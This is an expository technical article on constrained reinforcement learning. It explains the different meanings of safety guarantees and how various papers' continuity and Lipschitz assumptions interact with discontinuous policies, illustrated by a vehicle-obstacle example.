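# Discontinuous policies and safety guarantees in constrained reinforcement learning

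## Constrained reinforcement learning and the meanings of a safety guarantee

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error. At each step it observes the state of some system (a vehicle's position and heading, say), takes an action (a steering angle) and receives a reward, which is a number that scores what just happened. Its policy is the rule it learns for choosing actions based on states. Constrained reinforcement learning, often called safe reinforcement learning, adds limits that the policy must respect while earning reward, such as avoiding an obstacle or not draining the battery. Most examples come from robotics and driving, but *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) also lists healthcare and the fine-tuning of language models.

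Many methods in this field, and many of their proofs, assume some form of smoothness, which fits some tasks poorly. For example, a vehicle approaching an obstacle in the middle of the road should pass it on the left if the vehicle is left of center and on the right if it is right of center, so its steering has to switch somewhere in between. Whether a learned policy can make that switch, and what a safety proof guarantees if it does, depends on what "safe" and "continuous" mean. Both words have several meanings in this field that people conflate.

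### The constrained Markov decision process

The standard model of the learning problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function $r(s,a)$, a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes a reward count for less the later it arrives. A constrained MDP adds a cost function $c(s,a)$ and a budget $d$. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, write the problem in the usual way:

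$$\max_\pi \; J_r(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d .$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $J_r$ is its expected return and $J_c$ is its expected cost. Both expectations average over the starting state, the randomness of the system and any randomness in the policy. A policy is feasible if its expected cost is within the budget.

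Subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward for each unit of cost would instead require someone to guess the right exchange rate between reward and harm. The most common solution method finds this rate, the multiplier $\lambda$, during training. It maximises the Lagrangian, $J_r(\pi)-\lambda\,(J_c(\pi)-d)$, and raises $\lambda$ while the policy is over budget. Wachi and colleagues attribute much of this formulation's popularity to cost having the same mathematical form as return, which allows the two to be added together and standard methods to be applied to both.

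A small driving task makes all this concrete. The vehicle is a point at position $(x,y)$. It starts at $x=0$, with $y$ anywhere from −0.8 to 0.8, and moves forward at fixed speed 1, so that after time $t$ it has reached $x=t$. Its only choice is a lateral speed $u$ between −1 and 1, where positive $u$ moves it up, towards larger $y$. An obstacle fills the rectangle from $x=1$ to 1.5 and from $y=-0.4$ to 0.4. Grazing the edge counts as getting past. The reward penalises steering, so the task is to get past with as little of it as possible, and cost accrues at rate 1 while the vehicle is inside the rectangle. (Time is continuous here, so the sums above become integrals.)

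### Four guarantees

**Expected cost within budget.** Suppose the start is uniformly random and nothing is discounted. A vehicle that never steers hits the obstacle from half of the starts and spends 0.5 time units inside it each time, so its expected cost is 0.25. If the budget is 0.25, this policy is feasible, and it is optimal because it involves no steering. That budget is very loose, but even a budget of 0.001 allows a policy to drive straight through the obstacle from one start in 500. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026) points out that expected cost reflects safety only in aggregate and gives the learner less to learn from as violations become rarer.

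**Violation with at most a given probability.** This guarantee requires the state to stay in the permitted region for the whole run with probability at least $1-\delta$. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) compares it with the first guarantee and stresses that the two are not equivalent. The policy that drives through the middle from one start in 500 has expected cost 0.001, and so does a policy that clips a corner of the obstacle for 0.001 time units from every start. The first policy violates the constraint in 0.2% of runs and the second in all of them.

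When time runs in discrete steps, a limit on the expected number of steps spent in the forbidden region guarantees the same limit on the probability of ever entering it, but the converse does not hold. This follows because the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, which here equals the expected number of unsafe steps. So, as Wachi and colleagues show, limiting that number to 0.01 ensures a violation probability of at most 0.01, and the actual probability is usually lower. The count must be undiscounted. With $\gamma=0.99$, a collision at step 300 adds only about 0.05 to the sum, so the discounted sum no longer bounds the violation probability.

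Averaging over time can make a safety guarantee too weak. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) replaces the probability that a whole run is safe with the probability of being safe at a given step, averaged over the steps, and notes that this condition is necessary but not sufficient for the original one. If every run of 100 steps spends exactly one step in the obstacle, the average is 0.99, which meets a requirement of 0.98 even though no run is safe throughout.

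**No violation on any run from any permitted start.** This is the state-wise constraint. Zhao, He and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, argue that many real limits are of this kind: collision avoidance depends on where the car is now, and a good average is no consolation. Zou, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Bifurcation in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

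$$h(x(t))\le 0\quad\text{for all } t\in[0,T]\text{ and all } x(0)\in X_{\text{init}},$$

where $x(t)$ is the whole state at time $t$, $h$ is positive exactly on the forbidden states, $T$ is the length of a run and $X_{\text{init}}$ is the set of permitted starts. They still average the reward over starts. They do not average the constraint.

In their survey, Wachi and colleagues state the strictest constraints slightly differently, as conditions that hold with probability 1. The two versions are equivalent for most purposes, but the difference matters for a policy that is, or should be, discontinuous. Under a uniformly random start, each point has probability zero (the distribution is atomless), so a policy that crashed only from exactly $y=0$ would pass the probability-1 test but fail the test of Zou and colleagues.

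In *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, McMahan (2024) distinguishes almost-sure constraints, which limit the total cost at the end of every possible run, from anytime constraints, which limit the running total at every moment. Suppose a car can burn 2 units of fuel before its tank is empty. A plan to burn 3 units and then refuel by 2 has a final total of 1, which satisfies the almost-sure constraint, but it violates the anytime constraint because the car would run out of fuel before refueling.

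To satisfy a state-wise constraint, a policy must also avoid states from which a later violation is inevitable. At $x=0.9$, $y=0.2$, for example, the vehicle is outside the obstacle but will crash whatever it does, because it needs to move 0.2 sideways in the remaining 0.1 time units and its top lateral speed is 1. The safe set consists of the states from which some policy can satisfy the constraint forever. Before the vehicle reaches the obstacle, these are the states with $|y|\ge x-0.6$, so a vehicle on the centre line must commit to a side by $x=0.6$. Hao and colleagues instead use "safe set" for the states that satisfy the constraint at the present moment, and call the states from which a particular policy stays safe that policy's feasible set.

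**No violation during training.** The first three guarantees describe one policy, but a learner goes through thousands and may have to try each of them on the real system. Zhao and colleagues distinguish safety after convergence, where only the final policy must be feasible, from safety during training, where every intermediate policy must be. The Lagrangian method offers only the weaker kind, safety after convergence. Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018) observe in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* that its policy is safe only asymptotically, with little assurance about any particular iteration.

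Experts do not always agree about which kind of safety guarantee an algorithm provides. Chow and colleagues class constrained policy optimisation, a widely used method that limits how far each update can move the policy, as safe during training. Zou and colleagues credit it with "near-constraint satisfaction", and the table in Wachi and colleagues' survey lists no safety guarantee of either kind for it. They probably disagree because they apply different standards for what counts as safe. The method comes with a bound on how badly an update can violate the constraint, which is weaker than a guarantee of no violation.

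"During training" can also be added to any of the first three guarantees, and this is where the terms are most misleading. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Zuo and Stradi, 2026) uses "hard" for an expected-cost budget that holds in every training episode, with high probability. The learner starts with a known policy that is safely under budget. To try a new candidate, it tosses a weighted coin at the start of the episode and runs either the known policy or the candidate to the end. Suppose the budget is 1, the known policy costs at most 0.5, and the most pessimistic estimate for the candidate is 1.5. Each policy is then chosen with probability one half, so the expected cost is at most 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1. This meets the budget only on average over the coin toss, and once the coin has picked the candidate, the expected cost of that episode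 may be 1.5.

"Zero violation" in a constrained MDP means that the policy does not overshoot its constraint budget, which does not guarantee zero crashes. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) distinguishes relaxed feasibility, which allows the returned policy a small overshoot $\varepsilon$, from strict feasibility, which allows none. Strict feasibility multiplies the number of learning episodes by about $H^2/\zeta^2$, where $H$ is the length of an episode and $\zeta$ measures how much room the constraints leave. For $H=10$ and $\zeta=0.5$, that is a factor of 400.

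Wendl and colleagues prove a safety guarantee for continuous states and actions. At each step, their algorithm adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the further cost if a cautious backup policy took over after the next action. If the total is below the budget, the learned policy acts. Otherwise the backup acts. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the constraint, which is again on the expected cost, holds in every training episode. The theorem assumes that the backup policy is safe and that the dynamics, reward and cost are Lipschitz, a form of smoothness defined below.

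"With high probability" in such theorems usually refers to the randomness in the training data, not the randomness within any one run. Mestres and colleagues' bound holds over $K$ updates with probability at least $1-K\bar\delta$, so with $\bar\delta=0.0001$ and 1,000 updates the confidence is at least 90%. The constraint inside the bound may itself be a probability, such as a collision in at most 1% of runs. If each update uses 100 runs, the guarantee permits about 1,000 collisions during training, and the theorem's error term for biased or noisy estimates permits more.

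### Policies, continuity and the Lipschitz constant

A deterministic policy assigns one action to each state. For example, the rule $u=0.5y$ always gives $u=0.1$ at $y=0.2$. A stochastic policy assigns each state a probability distribution over actions and samples an action from it. At $y=0.2$, one such policy steers at +0.4 with probability 0.7 and at −0.4 with probability 0.3. Its mean action is 0.16, which it never takes. McMahan objects that stochastic policies can behave badly, like a self-driving car that changes lanes at random. However, the best policy under an expected-cost budget sometimes has to be stochastic.

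A deterministic policy $\pi$ is continuous if, for every state $s$ and tolerance $\varepsilon>0$, there is a distance $\eta>0$ such that all states within $\eta$ of $s$ get an action within $\varepsilon$ of $\pi(s)$. The rule $u=0.5y$ is continuous. For example, the action changes by at most 0.01 if $y$ changes by at most 0.02. The rule "$u=0.4$ if $y\ge 0$, otherwise $u=-0.4$" is discontinuous at $y=0$ because states with $y$ below 0, even arbitrarily close to it, get an action that differs by 0.8.

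The Lipschitz constant puts a number on steepness. It is the smallest $L$ for which

$$|\pi(s)-\pi(s')|\le L\,|s-s'|\quad\text{for all states } s,s'.$$

The Lipschitz constant of $u=0.5y$ is 0.5. For a ramp that climbs from −0.4 at $y=-0.01$ to 0.4 at $y=0.01$ and is flat elsewhere, the constant is 0.8/0.02 = 40. For the rule that jumps, it is infinite, because the action changes by 0.8 between $y=-0.001$ and $y=0.001$, a ratio of 400, and the ratio grows without limit as the two points move closer together. A function with a finite Lipschitz constant is continuous, but a continuous function can have an infinite one. For example, $\sqrt{|y|}$ is continuous, but it rises by 0.01 between $y=0$ and $y=0.0001$, a ratio of 100, and the ratio grows without limit closer to zero.

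Ordinary neural networks fall on the continuous side. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant and applies an activation function such as $\max(0,z)$ or $\tanh z$. All of these operations are continuous, and a chain of continuous functions is continuous. Two units are enough for the ramp above:

$$u=40\max(0,\,y+0.01)-40\max(0,\,y-0.01)-0.4 .$$

Larger weights make the ramp steeper, but no finite weights turn it into a jump. At $y=0$, this network steers neither way. Zou and colleagues criticize standard practice because, for continuous states and actions, the usual network gives a continuous policy whether or not anyone decided that it should.

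The same limitation appears outside safety research. *Implicit Offline Reinforcement Learning via Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a task in which an agent must go to whichever of two goals is further left, so the correct action changes abruptly when one goal moves past the other. Ordinary networks fitted intermediate values near this change.

A policy can be discontinuous even when its network is continuous, for example when a final step picks the highest-scoring action from a list. *Metrics and continuity in reinforcement learning* (2021) proves that when the state space is connected (all in one piece) and the actions are discrete, a continuous deterministic policy must take the same action everywhere. On such a state space, a deterministic policy that sometimes chooses "left" and sometimes "straight" or "right" must therefore have a jump. Jumps are rare only in policies with continuous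 actions, like the vehicle's lateral speed.

The vehicle's least-steering policy has such a jump. From a start at $y=0.1$, passing above the obstacle takes 0.3 of sideways movement and passing below takes 0.5, so the vehicle goes above. It does the same from every start with $0<y<0.4$, and goes below when $-0.4<y<0$. Starts with $|y|\geq 0.4$ need no steering. If the vehicle spreads its steering evenly over the time before it reaches the obstacle, it chooses $u=0.39$ at $y=0.01$ and $u=-0.39$ at $y=-0.01$. At $y=0$ both sides require the same amount of steering, so the vehicle can choose either, but the action changes by 0.8 across that point. Zou and colleagues, who use a realistic steering model, find the same jump in the optimal steering angle at the centre of the road and call this kind of policy bifurcated.

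## Which smoothness assumptions safe reinforcement learning makes, and what each is for

A jump in the policy breaks some safety proofs and leaves others intact, depending on what each proof assumes to be smooth. Papers on safe reinforcement learning use "smooth" and "continuous" for at least five different things:

- The policy is continuous in the state, so nearby positions of the vehicle get similar steering.
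- Expected return and expected cost are smooth in the policy's parameters, so a slight change to the network's weights changes these averages slightly and predictably.
- The dynamics are Lipschitz, so similar steering from similar positions leads to similar next positions.
- The cost function, or the function that certifies safety, is regular: it has no sudden steps, or it has a gradient everywhere.
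- The policy is continuous only because its network is, and no theorem asks for it.

These properties can hold or fail separately. After a short time $\Delta$, the vehicle's lateral position is $y+u\Delta$, which varies smoothly with position and steering, so the dynamics are Lipschitz even when the policy is discontinuous. The cost jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of the obstacle, so it is discontinuous under every policy.

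### Continuity in the state

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017) make the clearest use of a continuous policy, in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*. They want a system to stay near a target state, such as a pendulum balanced upright, while it learns. They use a Lyapunov function $v$, which is zero at the target and positive elsewhere, like height in a bowl. If every step lowers $v$ throughout the region where $v\le c$, except at the target, then a run that starts in the region never leaves it and eventually approaches the target. They call this a region of attraction and treat leaving it as the failure to avoid.

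No computer can check infinitely many states one by one, so they check a grid and require $v$ to drop by a margin at each grid point. Let $x$ be any state and $\bar x$ a grid point within distance $\tau$ of it. The values $v(x)$ and $v(\bar x)$ differ by at most $L_v\tau$, where $L_v$ is the Lipschitz constant of $v$. The actions at the two states differ by at most $L_\pi\tau$, so the next states differ by at most $L_f(1+L_\pi)\tau$, and the values of $v$ there by at most $L_vL_f(1+L_\pi)\tau$. The required margin is the sum of the two differences in $v$:

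$$L_{\Delta v}\,\tau=\big[L_vL_f(L_\pi+1)+L_v\big]\,\tau .$$

If $v$ drops by more than this at $\bar x$, it must also drop at $x$. The real dynamics are unknown, so the algorithm uses the most pessimistic value that its learned model allows for $v$ at the next state. The guarantee holds with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $\delta$ is the chance that the model's error bounds are wrong.

As an example, the system $x_{t+1}=x_t+u_t$ on the interval from −1 to 1 has target 0, $v(x)=x^2$ and no model error. The policy $u=-0.5x$ halves the distance to the target at each step. With $L_v=2$, $L_f=1$ and $L_\pi=0.5$, $L_{\Delta v}=2\times1.5+2=5$. If grid points are 0.02 apart, every state is within 0.01 of one, so the margin is $5\times0.01=0.05$. At $x=0.5$, $v$ drops by 0.1875, from 0.25 to 0.0625. This exceeds the margin, which certifies every state from 0.49 to 0.51.

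The test passes at grid points with $|x|\ge0.26$. Closer to the target, $v$ does not drop by the required 0.05, in some places because $v$ is itself smaller than that. Berkenkamp and colleagues therefore assume an initial policy that is already stable in a small region around the target, and their algorithm assumes the required drop there.

If the policy instead uses $u=-1.5x$ from $x=0.51$ upwards, the state 0.51 moves to −0.255 rather than 0.255. The change is harmless because $v$ is the same at both points. But the action now jumps by 0.51, which makes $L_\pi$ and therefore the margin infinite, so no drop in $v$ is large enough to pass.

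The theorem's strictness is justified. A policy could use $u=-0.5x$ everywhere except between 0.505 and 0.515, where it pushes outward by 0.5. This policy sends the state 0.51 to 1.01, outside the permitted interval. But it matches the original policy at every grid point, including the nearest ones, 0.50 and 0.52, so checking only the grid points cannot distinguish the two.

Replacing the harmless jump with a steep ramp makes the theorem apply again, but a useful margin then requires a much finer grid. If the policy moves from one rule to the other between 0.509 and 0.511, then $L_\pi=256$ and $L_{\Delta v}=516$. On the same grid the margin is 5.16, although $v$ never exceeds 1. Reducing the margin back to 0.05 requires a grid about 100 times finer, or roughly 10,000 times as many points for a system with two state variables. With a Lipschitz constant computed separately for each part of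 the state space, only the ramp would need the fine grid.

Continuity is also needed in this certificate to guarantee that a run reaches the target. A run stays in the region if $v$ drops at every state, but it reaches the target only if the drops don't shrink to zero first. Suppose the policy is $u=-(x-0.5)/2$ above 0.5 and $u=-0.5x$ elsewhere. From 0.9 the state moves to 0.7, 0.6, 0.55 and so on. It gets closer to the target at every step but never gets below 0.5. A continuous policy rules this out because the drop then has a positive minimum over any closed, bounded region that excludes the target.

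Berkenkamp and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 32 units to balance a simulated pendulum, which never fell during training. They estimated the network's Lipschitz constant conservatively and included the margin in the training objective, so training discouraged steep policies. They also used narrower error bounds than the theorem requires. These bounds hold with high probability at each state separately, which is a weaker guarantee than the theorem's bounds give by holding with high probability at all states at once.

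### Lipschitz dynamics, and noise as a substitute

Lipschitz dynamics allow a learner to draw conclusions about actions it has not tried. Suppose a state-action pair is known to lead to $v\le0.2$, the certified region is $v\le0.3$, and $L_vL_f=2$. Any pair within distance 0.05 of the known one also leads back into the region, so Berkenkamp and colleagues' algorithm may try it. If the dynamics can jump, as when a car's tyres meet a patch of ice, data from one side of the jump do not bound the outcome on the other.

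Lipschitz dynamics also limit how much errors in a learned model can grow. An error in predicting one step can grow by a factor of $L_f(1+L_\pi)$ at each later step, and this factor is infinite if the policy jumps. For $L_f=1$ and $L_\pi=0.5$, the factor is 1.5, so an error of 0.001 can grow to about 3.3 over 20 steps.

In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) get around this by assuming that Gaussian noise disturbs the state at every step. They note that assuming Lipschitz costs, rewards, dynamics and policies instead would allow a wider class of noise, but the amount of data needed would then grow exponentially with episode length.

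To see why noise helps, suppose the model's prediction is off by 0.001 at each step and the noise has standard deviation 0.1. The probability of any event then differs by at most about 0.004 between the predicted and true distributions of the next state. Over 20 steps these differences add up to at most 0.08, so the expected value of a total cost between 0 and 1 is off by at most that much. This bound holds however abruptly the policy changes with the state, because it depends on the probabilities of events, not on the distance between two runs.

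Vignola and colleagues assume that the starting model is Lipschitz, and so is the kernel, a function that determines how strongly observations at one point inform predictions at another. But none of the five assumptions in their problem setting restricts how the policy varies with the state. Discontinuous policies are acceptable because the dynamics include Gaussian noise. That noise can also push the state anywhere, however improbably, so no policy can keep a vehicle out of an obstacle with certainty. Their guarantee therefore covers only expected cost, not a strict state-wise constraint.

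Wendl and colleagues assume both Gaussian noise and Lipschitz dynamics. The penalty for model uncertainty in their safety theorem is inversely proportional to the noise level, but it doesn't depend explicitly on any of their Lipschitz constants. They also require the optimal policy to have a bounded probability density over actions, which rules out deterministic policies because they put all their probability on one action.

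### Regular costs and barrier functions

The most natural cost function often violates the smoothness assumption made about it. A cost of 1 inside an obstacle and 0 outside is not Lipschitz, so Wendl and colleagues' theorem does not cover it. The theorem would cover a cost that rises gradually from 0 to 1 over the last few centimetres before the obstacle. Vignola and colleagues need only a bounded cost, because noise again provides the smoothing.

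Smoothing a cost can also weaken the safety guarantee based on it. Hao and colleagues measure risk from the size of a violation, $\max\{g(x),0\}$, where $g$ is positive on forbidden states. They prove that their risk measure is zero at exactly those states from which a deterministic policy stays safe, and the proof does not assume that the policy is continuous. However, the maximum has a kink at $g=0$, so for training they replace it with a smooth approximation. This approximation is still positive on permitted states, by up to $(\log 2)/\kappa$, or about 0.07 for a sharpness setting of $\kappa=10$. The exact result therefore no longer applies, and in practice they treat any sufficiently small risk as zero.

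Control barrier functions, a widely used tool for state-wise constraints in continuous time, put demands on both the certificate and the controller. A barrier function $h$ is at most zero on the states that the controller must stay in and positive outside. If the state moves with velocity $F(x,u)$, the controller must choose an action $u$ that satisfies

$$\nabla h(x)\cdot F(x,u)\le-\alpha\,h(x),$$

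where $\alpha$ is a positive constant. The left side is the rate at which $h$ changes. On the boundary, where $h=0$, it must not be positive, so the state cannot cross. The theorem behind this step, Nagumo's theorem, concludes that runs stay inside a set if the velocity never points out of it at the boundary and each starting state has exactly one trajectory.

The theory assumes a locally Lipschitz controller, one with a finite Lipschitz constant in some neighbourhood of every state, because together with Lipschitz dynamics this ensures that a trajectory exists and is unique. Continuity alone does not guarantee uniqueness. For example, the velocity $\dot x=2\sqrt{|x|}$ is continuous and is zero at the boundary of the set $x\le0$, so it does not point outward there. Staying at 0 forever is a valid trajectory, but $x(t)=t^2$ also starts at 0 and satisfies the equation for $t\ge0$, and it leaves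 the set immediately.

If the controller is discontinuous, a trajectory may not exist. Suppose the vehicle steers at −1 when $y\ge0$ and at +1 when $y<0$. Once it reaches $y=0$, it cannot move down, because it would immediately have to move up again, and it cannot stay, because the controller never sets its speed to zero. A real vehicle would switch rapidly back and forth. Nagumo's theorem is about where trajectories go, so it gives no guarantee when none exists. If a trajectory exists and the barrier inequality also holds just outside the set, the trajectory need not be unique, because $h$ then shrinks whenever it is positive.

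The barrier function must be differentiable, because the inequality uses its gradient. For the vehicle, the boundary of the safe set gives $h=x-0.6-|y|$ ahead of the obstacle, which has a corner at $y=0$, exactly where the least-steering policy jumps. Rounding off the corner still leaves a point where no lateral speed satisfies the inequality. Suppose a smooth $h$ marks a bounded patch around the obstacle as unsafe and has a nonzero gradient along the patch's edge. At the patch's leftmost point, the edge runs straight across the road, so steering does not change $h$ to first order, while the vehicle's forward motion raises it.

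### Smoothness in the parameters

Gradient-based training requires a different kind of regularity, in which expected return and cost respond predictably to small changes in the policy's parameters $\theta$. This can hold even if the policy is discontinuous in the state. Suppose the vehicle steers at 0.4 if $y\ge\theta$ and at −0.4 otherwise, so that $\theta$ is the location of the jump. With a uniformly random start and a small $\theta$, only starts between 0 and $\theta$ lead to a collision, and the vehicle leaves the obstacle after $|y|/0.4$ time units, where $y$ is the starting position. The expected cost is $\theta^2/1.28$, which is a smooth function of $\theta$.

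Conversely, the expected cost of a smooth policy can jump as its parameter changes. Let the vehicle always start at $y=0.2$ and steer at a constant speed $\theta$, and let the cost be 1 for any collision. This policy ignores the state, so its Lipschitz constant is 0. But the vehicle gets past if $\theta=0.2$ and crashes if $\theta=0.199$. The gradient of the cost is zero on both sides of the jump, so it can't be used to detect the jump.

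Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés (2025), in *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Anytime Safety Guarantees via Robust Safe Gradient Flow*, use parameter smoothness to keep every policy within budget during training. (Mestres also led the 2026 work on violation probabilities described earlier.) They take the barrier argument and apply it to $\theta$ in place of the vehicle's position. Let $V(\theta)$ be the expected cost minus the budget, so that a feasible policy has $V(\theta)\le0$. Their algorithm looks for the direction $\xi$ closest to the one that improves the return fastest, subject to

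$$\alpha V(\theta)+\nabla V(\theta)\cdot\xi+\tfrac{\beta}{2}\|\xi\|^2\le0 .$$

They use Nagumo's theorem to prove that the set of feasible parameters is forward invariant, meaning that training that starts inside it stays there. The trajectory here is the path of the network's weights during training. The locally Lipschitz condition they prove for this path concerns $\theta$. Their "safe" set is a set of policies that meet an expected-cost constraint.

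Real training moves in steps of some size $\eta$, and this is where smoothness matters most. If the gradient of $V$ has Lipschitz constant $L$, a standard bound gives

$$V(\theta+\eta\xi)\le V(\theta)+\eta\,\nabla V(\theta)\cdot\xi+\tfrac{L\eta^2}{2}\|\xi\|^2\le(1-\alpha\eta)\,V(\theta)\quad\text{if }\eta\le\beta/L .$$

With $\alpha=1$ and $\eta=0.1$, a policy that is 0.2 under budget is still at least 0.18 under budget after the update. Without a finite $L$, no step size is small enough to guarantee this. The algorithm has to estimate $V$ and its gradient from episodes, so the guarantee holds with a chosen probability and only with enough episodes.

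To make $V$ smooth, Mestres and colleagues assume that the gradient of the log-probability of each action is Lipschitz in $\theta$, separately at each state. This does not restrict how the probabilities vary between states. Suppose the vehicle can only steer up or down, and it steers up with probability $0.05+0.9\,\sigma(\theta)$ if $y\ge0$ and $0.05+0.9\,\sigma(-\theta)$ if $y<0$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. This policy meets the condition, even though at $\theta=3$ the probability of steering up jumps from about 0.09 to about 0.91 as $y$ increases through 0.

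Mestres and colleagues require the policy to give every action a probability above some positive $\nu$ at every state, so their theorems exclude all deterministic policies, continuous or not. They need this because their algorithm reuses episodes from older policies, weighting each by how much more or less likely the current policy is to take the same actions. With $\nu=0.05$ and ten-step episodes, the requirement bounds each weight by $20^{10}$, or about $10^{13}$. If the log-probabilities are also Lipschitz in the policy parameters $\theta$ with constant 1, and the old and new parameters are 0.1 apart, the bound falls to $e^{10\times0.1}\approx2.7$.

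Hao and colleagues' guarantee that return and risk improve simultaneously depends on the same kind of bound. They state it under "standard smoothness assumptions," with exact gradients and a limited step size.

Primal-dual methods, which update the policy and the multiplier $\lambda$ in turn, need regularity in $\theta$ for the same reason. The usual gradient estimate multiplies the derivative of $\log\pi_\theta(a|s)$ with respect to $\theta$ by the return or cost that followed. It takes this derivative at each state separately, without comparing actions at neighbouring states. Updating $\lambda$ requires only an estimate of how far the policy's cost is above or below its limit.

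Constrained policy optimisation and its relatives also compare policies rather than states. Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, start from an identity that holds for any two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$:

$$J(\pi')-J(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi'},\,a\sim\pi'}\big[A^{\pi}(s,a)\big].$$

Here $A^\pi(s,a)$ is the advantage, which measures how much better it is to take action $a$ once than to follow $\pi$ throughout, and $d^{\pi'}$ is the distribution of states that the new policy visits. The learner has data only from the old policy, so it uses $d^\pi$ in place of $d^{\pi'}$. Hazra and colleagues bound the resulting error by a term proportional to $\sqrt{\delta}$, where $\delta$ is the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies. This divergence measures how much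 the policies' action probabilities differ at the same state, and a trust region is a limit on it.

A trust region that limits the average KL divergence between successive policies permits a jump in the policy but slows how fast the jump can move. Suppose the steering is Gaussian with standard deviation 0.1 and mean 0.4 above the centre line and −0.4 below it. If an update moves the jump from $y=0$ to $y=0.01$, the mean changes by 0.8 at the states in between, where the divergence is $0.8^2/(2\times0.1^2)=32$. If the visited states are spread evenly from −0.8 to 0.8, one in 160 is affected, so the average divergence is 0.2. With a limit of 0.01, the jump could move by only 0.0005 per update. For deterministic policies, the divergence is infinite wherever the old and new actions differ, so this type of trust region needs some randomness in the policy.

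Hazra and colleagues also assume Slater's condition, which requires at least one policy to be strictly under budget. They use it to prove that a large enough penalty for exceeding the budget gives the same solution as the constraint. The word "smooth" in their description of the method refers to this penalty, whose slope changes gradually where the constraint begins to bind.

A Lyapunov function can also certify that a policy is safe without assuming that the policy is continuous. Chow and colleagues require their function to be at least the immediate cost plus its own expected value at the next state, for every state. Any policy that passes this check stays within the cost budget. To show that an optimal policy is among those that pass, they assume that a known baseline policy is "sufficiently close to an optimal policy" in total variation, which is the largest difference between the probabilities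 that the two policies assign to the same set of actions.

This condition can be more demanding than a Lipschitz condition. With runs of at most 10 steps, a cost of up to 1 per step, a budget of 1 and a baseline cost of 0.5, the baseline and optimal policies may differ by at most 0.0025 at any state. Deterministic policies differ by either 0 or 1 at each state, so a deterministic baseline can satisfy the condition for a deterministic optimal policy only if the two are identical.

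### Continuity that comes from the network

Policies are often continuous because ordinary neural networks represent continuous functions, and because gradient training works best when everything between the parameters and the executed action is differentiable. No safety theorem depends on this continuity, and it can prevent a policy from being safe. Zou and colleagues prove that on some tasks every continuous policy violates the state-wise constraint from some permitted starting state.

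Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, set out the practical case for smoothness. A conventional safety filter lets the learned policy act while a safety margin is large enough and otherwise substitutes a backup action. This switch is abrupt, and once the backup takes over, the executed action no longer depends on the learned policy's parameters. The gradient is then zero, so the learner gets no direct information about how to avoid the next intervention. Their system, AutoSafe, mixes the two actions instead:

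$$\tilde a=(1-\lambda(s))\,a^{\text{learned}}+\lambda(s)\,a^{\text{safe}} .$$

Here $\lambda(s)$ is a weight between 0 and 1 that rises with risk. (It is unrelated to the Lagrange multiplier.) Cao and colleagues note that a mixture of two valid actions is valid if the set of available actions is convex, meaning it contains every action between any two of its members. The steering therefore stays within its mechanical limits, but the mixed action may still be unsafe, because the set of safe actions need not be convex.

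Mixing the learned and backup actions can fail in the obstacle example. Suppose the vehicle starts at $y=0$, the learned policy steers up at 0.35 and the backup steers down at 0.45. The learned action would fall 0.05 short of the required clearance, and the backup action would exceed it by 0.05. Cao and colleagues derive the mixing weight by assuming that the safety margin changes linearly between the two actions, which here gives $\lambda=0.5$. The mixed action is −0.05, which sends the vehicle almost straight into the obstacle, 0.35 short of the required clearance. AutoSafe allows additional checks on specific actions as hard triggers, which could catch this case but would make the policy discontinuous again.

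Wendl and colleagues' switch to a backup policy is such a jump, even if both policies are continuous, and their safety theorem covers it.

### How many papers assume a continuous policy

Zou and colleagues claim that existing work on safe reinforcement learning implicitly assumes continuous policies. The eight papers below are a small test of that claim.

| Paper | Assumption | What it applies to | What it is for |
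|---|---|---|---|
| Berkenkamp and colleagues | Policies are "$L_\pi$-Lipschitz continuous"; so are the dynamics, with their own constants | Policy as a function of the state; dynamics | Extending the check from grid points to all states |
| Chow and colleagues | Baseline is "sufficiently close to an optimal policy" | Two policies at the same state | Ensuring that the certified policies include an optimal one |
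| Hazra and colleagues | "Slater's condition for strong duality" | The constrained problem | Replacing the constraint with a penalty |
| Mestres and colleagues | Expected return and cost are "twice continuously differentiable" | Functions of the parameters | Keeping each update within budget |
| Hao and colleagues | "Standard smoothness assumptions" | Return and risk as functions of the parameters | Finding a step size that improves both |
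| Wendl and colleagues | "Lipschitz continuous with known constants" | Dynamics, reward and cost | A condition of the safety and performance theorems |
| Vignola and colleagues | "The process noise is i.i.d. Gaussian" | Random disturbance of the state | Limiting the effect of model errors on expected cost |
| Cao and colleagues | The set of available actions is convex | Actions | Keeping mixed actions within the system's limits |

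Only one of the eight papers, by Berkenkamp and colleagues, requires the policy to be continuous in the state. Vignola and colleagues mention continuity as part of an alternative to Gaussian noise. The other six do not list it as a condition, although Cao and colleagues pursue smooth transitions as a design goal. This sample therefore gives little support to the claim as a description of what theorems assume, but it is too small and selective to settle the matter for the whole field.

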